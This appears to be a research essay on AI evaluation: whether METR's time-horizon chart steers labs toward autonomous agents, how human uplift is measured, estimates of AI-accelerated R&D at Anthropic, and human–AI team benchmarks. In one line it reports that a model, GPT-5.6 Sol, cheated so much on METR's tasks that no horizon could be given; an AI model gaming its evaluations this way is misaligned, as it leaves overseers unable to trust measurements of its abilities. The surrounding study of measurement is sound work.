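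The evidence suggests that labs would be building autonomous agents without METR's chart, and probably without any public leaderboard. The best-supported reason for building them is the wish to automate research, and customer demand explains much of the emphasis on coding. Metrics more plausibly influenced the order in which abilities arrived, and perhaps how much money labs could raise. They may also have drawn attention away from building AI that works with people, but that effect is harder to detect because it would consist of products that nobody built.

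### Could labs change direction?

Individual benchmarks are easy to replace. Most of those in the 2025 announcements were reported by only one developer, and OpenAI has already dropped SWE-bench Verified. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and METR rebuilt it with longer tasks in November. None of these changes led labs to build a different kind of system. In most of the replacements, the AI still works alone and a program grades the result.

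METR's staff now judge some work themselves instead of relying on automatic grading, a change that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed, according to Newsroom America. Naam points out that OpenAI and Google now publish time horizons based on real work inside the companies. They are still using METR's unit, but on different tasks. OpenAI also reports how often people step in, which isn't part of a standard autonomy benchmark. But it uses this figure to show how far agents are from working alone, not how well they work with people.

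Computing power is probably the easiest thing to redirect, even though it costs the most. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to it. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models. Within a week, the computing power that OpenAI gave Astra in the training it analysed fell by 59.2%, while other models received 17.2% more. That increase made up for about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI moved the chips to other models for similar research, so this doesn't show that its goals are equally flexible, but a lab could change its goals without being held back by its hardware.

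Training environments would take more work, because labs would have to add users to large collections of solo tasks and then check with real people that the training helped.

Staff skills and habits are harder to quantify. Pachocki says that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained in mathematics or other theoretical fields, a background that suits work with clear answers better than studies of how people use a product. Researchers are also coming to depend on agents. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. If people stopped giving that kind of help, a lab would need time to rebuild it.

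Labs also have a good reason to keep the autonomy tests in their safety rules, since the tests can reveal dangers. But a lab could keep those tests and still judge its products by how much they help people.

The labs' existing plans may be the biggest obstacle to changing course. OpenAI has publicly committed to building an automated researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on something similar. Abandoning those goals would be embarrassing and perhaps expensive. But a lab can change its priorities quickly when it sees a reason. OpenAI treated coding products as secondary for years, then made them central within months.

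Labs keep building autonomous agents mainly because they want them, so nobody has yet tested how hard it would be to switch to something else. The current evidence suggests at most a weak form of Arthur's lock-in. It could grow stronger if agents do more of the building of new agents, since each generation would make the next one cheaper to build. But the same agents could also help build tools for people, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

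### What evidence could settle the question?

Internal planning records would be the most useful evidence of whether the time-horizon chart directs research. If it does, budgets and training plans written after March 2025 should give target horizons, and labs should have ordered new training environments soon after new benchmarks came out. If the chart only records progress, it should appear mainly in presentations to investors, after the lab has decided what to build.

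Labs kept building coding agents after OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had recommended a very similar replacement, so this shows only that this particular benchmark wasn't essential.

METR's chart accidentally provided a better test. From May 2026, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so for six months the chart was a poor guide to which of the strongest models was ahead. A commenter on *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* adds that METR couldn't give a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. When METR published its longer tasks in November, the best models could do about a week of human work, so progress hadn't stalled. But labs had planned much of that training before May, and they could expect METR to produce a new chart eventually.

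An experiment could better distinguish these explanations. An evaluator could choose 20 comparable skills, test every new model on all of them, and publish the results for a random ten. After two years, it would retest all 20 with new private tasks to rule out simple score gaming. Models should have improved more at the ten published skills if metrics direct research, and about equally at both groups if the labs' own plans and customers do.

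## How is human uplift measured, and what has been found?

Outsiders would need a trustworthy measure of uplift to compare labs by how much their models help people. The most direct measure is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. METR has run two such trials with experienced programmers. In early 2025 it found that AI slowed them down. It repeated the trial in late 2025 but doesn't trust the results.

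### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, some through their own contacts and others by approaching active contributors to popular open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting new work.

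The programmers listed real jobs from their projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none if they didn't expect AI to help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

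It matters that they listed the tasks before the coin flip. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and both can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code or people may split one job into three. Here the job stayed the same and only the time could change:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

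Across 246 tasks of about two hours each, programmers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which means they worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

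The result covers 16 people who knew their code very well and probably had less to gain from help than most. At the low end of the interval, AI made almost no difference. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

The finding that people misjudge AI's effect on their work has held up better than the finding that AI slowed them down. People who had just spent weeks working with and without AI were wrong about its effect by about 40 percentage points, which is a problem for cheaper methods that rely on self-reports.

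### The late-2025 repeat

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in total.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning programmers went from a slowdown to a speed-up of about 1.2 times. But both late-2025 intervals include no effect, and METR (2026) called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown.

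The main problem was a selection effect. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR that they held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

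A small example shows how much of the benefit this can hide. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, or 20 hours in total. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, so the total falls to 14 hours, a saving of 30%. If the programmer withholds two of those four tasks from the trial, it will measure a saving of 19%. If they withhold all four, it will measure no saving.

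METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made participants less willing to put up with the inconvenience. Some were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. But METR thinks the main cause was that participants now expected more from AI.

The other problem was measuring how long each task took, because many programmers had started running several agents at once or doing something else while an agent worked. For example, a programmer might run three agents side by side and finish three tasks in three hours, when each task would take two hours by hand. Recording three hours for each task makes the tasks appear to take 50% longer with AI, although the programmer has done six hours of work in half the time.

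METR concluded that its figures probably understate the speed-up. That seems right, since the missing people and tasks are mostly those AI helps most. Time saved is also an incomplete measure. Some programmers said they now chose different tasks to suit the agents, or that the quality of the finished work differed, so the same number of hours could be worth more or less than before.

Recruiting people for an uplift trial gets harder as the AI tool gets more useful, because the comparison requires people to work without it. Autonomy benchmarks don't have this problem, since nobody has to give up the tool.

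### Why uplift costs more to measure

Trials of this sort also need many tasks, because some jobs take minutes and others take days. Suppose the natural logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of tasks would then take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the typical one, and a small effect of AI would be hard to see among such large differences. A standard rule of thumb gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

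tasks in each arm ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

In this calculation, an arm is the set of tasks done with AI or the set done without it, and the effect is the natural logarithm of the speed-up. A speed-up of 1.1, or 10%, gives an effect of 0.095, so each arm needs about 1,760 tasks. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, pay alone for both arms would exceed $1 million. Under the same assumptions, pay for the early-2025 trial was roughly $74,000.

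Programmers forecast how long each job will take before the coin flip, and the analysis can use these forecasts to remove some of the variation in job length. If someone predicted that a job would take six hours, and it did, its length is not evidence of AI's effect. Working backwards from the early-2025 interval gives a standard deviation of about 0.62 after this adjustment.

| Speed-up to detect | Tasks per arm, standard deviation 1 | Tasks per arm, standard deviation 0.62 |
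|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,760 | 680 |
| 1.5 | 97 | 37 |
| 2 | 33 | 13 |

These figures assume that tasks are independent. Results from the same programmer tend to resemble each other, so a real trial needs enough people as well as enough tasks. It helps to have each person work both with and without AI, because this removes differences in skill between people from the comparison.

If AI now doubles people's speed, a few dozen tasks should be enough to show it, provided people agree to do half of them without AI. Ranking labs is harder because two models might both double a programmer's speed, with one 10% faster than the other, and detecting that difference would still take the numbers in the top row. A trial that compared only the two models would at least let everyone work with AI.

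METR needed 2,529 hours of human work to time the tasks in its original autonomy suite, but it could reuse those times for every new model. In an uplift trial, researchers have to pay people again whenever the models change. Trials also take months. By the time METR explained in February 2026 why its second trial had failed, the tools people had used at the start of it were out of date. METR expects trials to become more expensive because doing a task without AI takes more and more extra effort.

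METR has considered other designs. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop people from withholding any, but the tasks would be less like their own work. It could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would also avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants. Shorter trials with better pay might make people less reluctant to join.

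### Asking people

Surveys are a much cheaper way to measure uplift. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported that AI made them about three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

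AI can increase a researcher's speed more than the value of their work. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week. But the project hardly needs a dashboard, so the researcher would never have spent a week on it. Counting such tasks by the time they would have taken without AI exaggerates what AI has added.

METR has several reasons to doubt even the value figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong people's estimates had been in the early-2025 trial. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public output of two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

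Looking back, the median survey respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Becker and colleagues were running their first trial at about that time, and the programmers in it thought AI had given them a similar gain when they were actually slower. The people and the questions differ, so the trial doesn't prove that the survey respondents were wrong, but it gives little reason to trust their memories.

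Labs also survey their own staff. In a spring 2026 survey about Mythos, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim literally, as staff getting four hours of every activity, including meetings and thinking, for each hour worked, and calls a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

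### Working backwards from code

Another approach starts with something a company can count. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, tried in July 2026 to work out what an eightfold rise in code would mean for research. Code is only one ingredient. A researcher also has to think of experiments, interpret them and talk to colleagues. The simplest version of Kwa's model is:

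researcher uplift = (rise in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work, which hardly changed the result. When he allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate was about 2.5.

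The result depends more on two inputs that nobody outside Anthropic can check. The first is the coding share, which Kwa fixed at 50% because that seemed reasonable to people he had asked. The second is how much of the new code is padding, since AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. The table shows the uplift for other coding shares and if half the new code is padding.

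| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if all the code counts (8 times) | Uplift if half is padding (4 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.6 |

Researchers may also produce code that works but isn't much needed. Kwa mentions a tool that colleagues at METR built to draw the links between a project's tasks. He thought such effects were unlikely to bring the uplift below 2, but noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

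Even a correct figure would describe only the researchers' uplift. AI progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments, which doesn't grow when people work faster. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which labour has slightly more than half the weight. Under that formula, a researcher uplift of 2.8 would make research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

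### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published a more direct estimate of AI R&D acceleration, based on data from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining records of computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

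METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic keeps for its own models, including unreleased ones. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. When METR added other companies' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4.

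The figure surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much either.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that guess implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. This is much weaker evidence than a trial, because there is no identical lab working without AI to compare Anthropic with. METR could rule out faster growth in training computing power as an explanation, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

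Readers can't check how METR reached the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because rivals would benefit from knowing what speeds up research. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But it depends on labs for this kind of access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

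The public part of the estimate is also somewhat circular. METR wanted to learn how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but measured this largely by how fast the resulting models improve on benchmarks, which the models mostly take without human help. If Anthropic had begun to train harder for the benchmarks in the index, the estimate would have risen even if its researchers had got no extra help from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's own warning that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

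Estimating each researcher's uplift from the pace of research requires more assumptions. Cotra (2026) made such an estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. Cotra reasoned that since the computing power wasn't growing any faster, the methods must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because the easy discoveries are made first, researchers would need still more help to keep up the pace, which brings the estimate to around 10 times.

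Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times, which Cotra notes is close to her own estimate. The match is weak support, because people have judged their own speed badly before. Greenblatt's formula in Kwa's note requires an uplift of only 3.5 times for the same doubling. Some of the difference comes from Cotra's allowance for discoveries getting harder, but even with a fairly good estimate of overall progress, estimates of how much AI helps a person can differ threefold.

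These estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. Cotra thinks METR's figures mean that the company has already crossed it, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic could still disagree about what the data meant despite sharing much of the same private data, whereas in an autonomy test a lab can at least point to the tasks a model passed.

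### Uplift depends on deployment

How much a model helps people can depend heavily on how they come to use it. Suppose two schools give their pupils the same AI tutor. At one, teachers build lessons around it and every pupil uses it. At the other, it is an optional link on a website that one pupil in ten opens.

A trial of access measures the average effect on everyone who could have used the tool, including those who didn't. If an AI tutor adds 5 points to the test score of each pupil who uses it, the average rises by 5 points in a school where every pupil uses it, but by only half a point in a school where one in ten does. In a school where pupils let the tutor do their homework, scores might fall.

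A stronger model would not help the pupils in the second school who never open it, and some of the gain in the first school might come from the teachers' lessons. Uplift depends on who is using the model, for what, and with how much guidance, so anyone who published an uplift figure would have to state those conditions. A given autonomy benchmark, by contrast, produces one score for a model, or at least one for each way of setting it up.

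### Uplift as a measure of danger

Uplift measurements can also serve as a warning when the task is harmful. Governments and labs worry that AI could help people with little training make biological weapons. Benchmarks of biological knowledge can't show how likely that is, because someone who has a correct answer still has to do the physical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group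 how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

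So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% would have required around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had. Even at its actual size, the trial took nearly 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests that the models helped people make progress even if they rarely helped them finish.

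Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. When people asked for specific genetic sequences and materials, the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice the errors.

AI helped beginners much more in computer-based tests than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%, and often brought them close to human experts or beyond them. Someone who had seen only these results would have expected far more from the laboratory trial, so an uplift study can still mislead if its test is unrealistic.

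The laboratory participants were beginners working alone, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the low completion rates don't show what a trained biologist could do with a current model.

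## What would labs build if they were judged by other metrics?

Researchers have mostly run uplift trials to learn how AI affects people's work, and nobody ranks labs by the results. Two position papers, one by Haupt and Brynjolfsson and the other by Kulveit and colleagues, propose making people a routine part of AI benchmarks. Both teams expect labs judged this way to build different systems.

### Two proposals for scoring people and AI together

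Researchers setting up one of Haupt and Brynjolfsson's centaur evaluations have to decide who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab recommends publishing scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and suggests reporting how much each extra minute of human time adds to the score. If a team scores 70 when the person spends 10 minutes and 78 when they spend 12, each extra minute adds 4 points. A model whose drafts are easy to correct would do well on this measure.

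Researchers could recruit paid participants online, compare models inside a working product, or hold competitions between teams. The cheapest way to start is to add human participants to an existing benchmark. According to its project page, the Stanford group is still preparing its own evaluations.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep autonomy benchmarks and add to them. They propose three tiers of testing:

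- Solo benchmarks, which are fast and cheap, for checking basic abilities.
- Tests with a simulated person, for trying out designs quickly.
- Tests with real people, for systems close to release.

Their measures also fall into three groups. Some cover the team's results, such as quality, speed and consistency. Others cover the effect on the person, including what they learn, how hard they have to think and whether they trust the AI when they should. The rest cover the collaboration, such as how much time communication takes and how well the team recovers from misunderstandings.

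For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after the trial to see whether they had learned anything.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson expect such tests to favour models that are helpful and easy to understand. Kulveit and colleagues expect labs to develop models that ask good questions, admit uncertainty, adjust to a user's expertise and help the user learn.

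### Replacing or complementing workers

Both proposals draw on the economic distinction between technology that substitutes for workers by doing their jobs and technology that complements them by making their time more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that substitutes can lower wages and increase inequality unless people find enough new work to do. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) accepts that automation raises productivity and that a fully automated economy could share its income widely. But people whose work nobody needed would have little bargaining power, so their incomes would depend on whoever controlled the technology.

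In the podcast episode *avi goldfarb on prediction machines*, the economist Avi Goldfarb disputes the idea that augmentation is good and automation is bad. He argues that automating one task can make a worker's remaining tasks more valuable. Suppose an accountant spends four hours per client on bookkeeping and four on advice. If AI takes over the bookkeeping, the accountant can advise twice as many clients, and may earn more if enough people want advice.

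In that case, an autonomy benchmark for bookkeeping would have helped produce a tool that complements accountants. So the effect on workers depends partly on how much of the job a benchmark covers. The economic worry applies more to tests of whole projects than to tests of single tasks.

### Does training for teamwork produce a different system?

Kulveit and colleagues cite evidence that the most accurate AI can be a worse teammate than a less accurate one. The evidence comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which studies a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. In the main setting, a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A person who works out the answer is always right but loses half a point for the effort, which leaves 0.5 points. They should therefore accept the AI's answer only if it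 is at least 75% likely to be correct, because accepting at 75% also earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average.

The table applies these rules to two hypothetical models that each advise on 100 decisions.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers, all correct | 40 | 60 |
| Unsure answers | 60, of which 42 correct | 40, of which 20 correct |
| Accuracy alone | 82% | 80% |
| Team's points | 40 + 60 × 0.5 = 70 | 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80 |

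Model C is more accurate, but the person still has to work out many of its correct answers again. Model D saves the person more work because it is confident more often.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected score, usually at some cost in accuracy. That score improved in 10 of 12 tests, but it also rises when a model is more confident in a correct answer. When the researchers counted only points, the team did worse in all eight tests on real data, which covered loans, reoffending and hospital deaths. A more thorough search on simplified data found models that earned more points, but on real data the gain was at most 0.007 points per decision.

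The study proves that accuracy and teamwork can conflict, but gives little evidence that the conflict matters much in practice. It also represented the person with a formula that always behaved rationally, so it can't show that real people struggle to predict complex models, although Kulveit and colleagues describe the finding that way.

Chess provides a clearer example. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong chess engines with Maia, an engine that imitates human players. They used a version of Maia that plays like someone in roughly the bottom fifth of players on an online chess site. Before each move, a coin flip decided which engine would play, and the two could not communicate.

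One engine looked two moves ahead, considered every possible result of the coin flips, and chose moves that would still work if Maia had to play next. Paired with Maia, it scored 66.5% against a team of Maia and Leela, a leading engine, but in ordinary chess it scored only 14% against Leela.

The researchers also measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. The new engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering that chance by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16. But the engine left its partner in positions that were easier to handle, and the partner's moves lowered the chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

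That engine had an exact model of its partner, which no AI has of a real person. Another engine learned by playing alongside Maia, and it also beat Leela's team while losing badly to Leela in ordinary chess. Both engines would have been considered failures if they were rated on solo games.

*CentaurBench* applies a similar test to language models on seven work tasks. In one version, a model does the task itself. In the other, it writes advice for a weaker model, which then does the task. The model that was best at doing the tasks was not the best adviser on five of the seven. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice, and only one model's advice helped on average. The advice again went to a machine, and other language models judged the results, so people might benefit from different advice.

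These experiments support the claim that a lab would get a different system if it trained for teamwork. CollabLLM, the small writing assistant that was rewarded in training for whole conversations, supports it too, and people tested that one. None of this work shows that a public score would lead a lab to train this way.

### Do people and AI do better together?

A team metric would be most useful if people and AI working together could beat either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

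When the person was better than the AI at the task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is worse at a task is also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, express the difference between these two comparisons as formulas:

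augmentation = team's score − person's score alone

synergy = team's score − the better of the two solo scores

Augmentation is another name for uplift. The first two rows of the table come from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. The third comes from CentaurEval, a test built by Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026).

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
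|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| CentaurEval programming tasks | 19% | 1% | 31% | +12 | +12 |

The largest uplift is on hotel reviews, where the AI would have done better alone. A lab judged by uplift could therefore do well just by making its model better at working alone. A lab judged by synergy could raise its score by making its model worse at working alone. For example, a model that refused to do anything until a person replied would score zero by itself. Ranking models by the team's result, with the same amount of human time for each, avoids both problems.

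CentaurEval found that people working with AI solved more tasks than either did alone, though its design partly guaranteed that they would beat the AI. Luo and colleagues kept only tasks that leading models almost always failed, so the AI's score of 0.67% alone was expected. The 45 participants, all computing students or recent graduates, each did two tasks with AI and two without. They solved 28 of 90 tasks with AI and 17 of 90 without, which is real evidence that AI helped them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that models newer than the mid-2025 ones they used may solve some of these tasks alone.

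Broader evidence on newer models is less encouraging. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their work for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, this time by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could contribute to the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Teams tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that this caused the difference.

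People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers from the 2024 review and reports that few experiments gave people a good chance to learn. Synergy was somewhat higher when participants found out whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with higher synergy when people also got this feedback and lower synergy when they didn't.

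Conversation seems to help too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and morality, first alone and then in conversation with a model. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by about 16. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone. In a separate experiment, people who saw the AI's advice but couldn't reply did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

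The two models' scores differed by 32 points when they worked alone, but the help they gave people differed by only about 8 points, with overlapping error ranges. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, and concluded that people adapt to the models but not yet the reverse. A lab judged by how well people and models score together would have a reason to build models that adapt to people. But both models are old, and the study used multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble most jobs.

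A team metric could also make a lab's progress look slow. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do typical tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%, whereas time horizons more than tripled each year in METR's original trend. The quality of the models' own work rose steadily with training compute, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed about the same.

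Merali thinks people stopped once the work seemed good enough. The pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 out of 7 earned the full bonus. But the average grade with AI was only 3.9, so most people still had a reason to do better. Participants also used a simple chatbot with few tools, which probably hid some of the newer models' advantages. Still, labs have little reason to advertise an 8% saving when investors would find tripling horizons more exciting.

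### A diagnosis study without a team

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

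These figures show whether the doctors or the system did better alone. A hospital would also want to know how doctors perform when they use the system, which the comparison did not test. If the doctors' successes on the hard cases were independent of the system's, they would be right on 36% of the 17% that it got wrong, or about 6% of all cases. A doctor who always knew whether to keep their own answer or accept the system's could then reach 89%. A doctor who overruled one in five of the system's correct answers would lose about 17 percentage points, and could end up well below the system's 83%.

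Working with a doctor could lower the system's score or raise it. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that a much weaker human partner would lower the score, while Riedl and Weidmann's suggest that conversation might raise it. A developer would build different products depending on which happened. If doctors lowered the score, the developer could either remove them from the decision or work on showing them when the system is reliable. The system's solo scores favour removing doctors, because nobody measured what showing them when to rely on it might achieve.

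*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies of doctors working with AI. Most report benefits, but the studies usually measured performance on a single task over a short period and seldom measured what happened to patients.

### Metrics between autonomy and uplift

Several newer metrics use realistic work or involve people without measuring uplift. GDPval's expert graders reward polish and judgment that a simple checking program would miss, but the model still works alone. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) focuses even more on autonomous work. It gives an agent the brief and files from a paid freelance project and compares the result with what a professional delivered. Helping the freelancer finish the project faster would not raise the agent's score.

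*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the freelance marketplace Upwork, added human feedback to this kind of test. It gave three models 322 simple jobs from the site. Freelancers graded the results, explained what was wrong with failed work, and let the models try again.

| Model | Jobs completed at first | After one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
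| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

After feedback from reviewers, GPT-5 moved from just behind Gemini to just ahead of it, although the differences are small. A lab that wanted a higher score on the second try would train its models to use criticism well. But some jobs might have passed on a second try without feedback, and the test doesn't compare the reviewers' time with the time they would have needed to do the jobs themselves. Upwork also has a commercial interest in showing that freelancers still add value.

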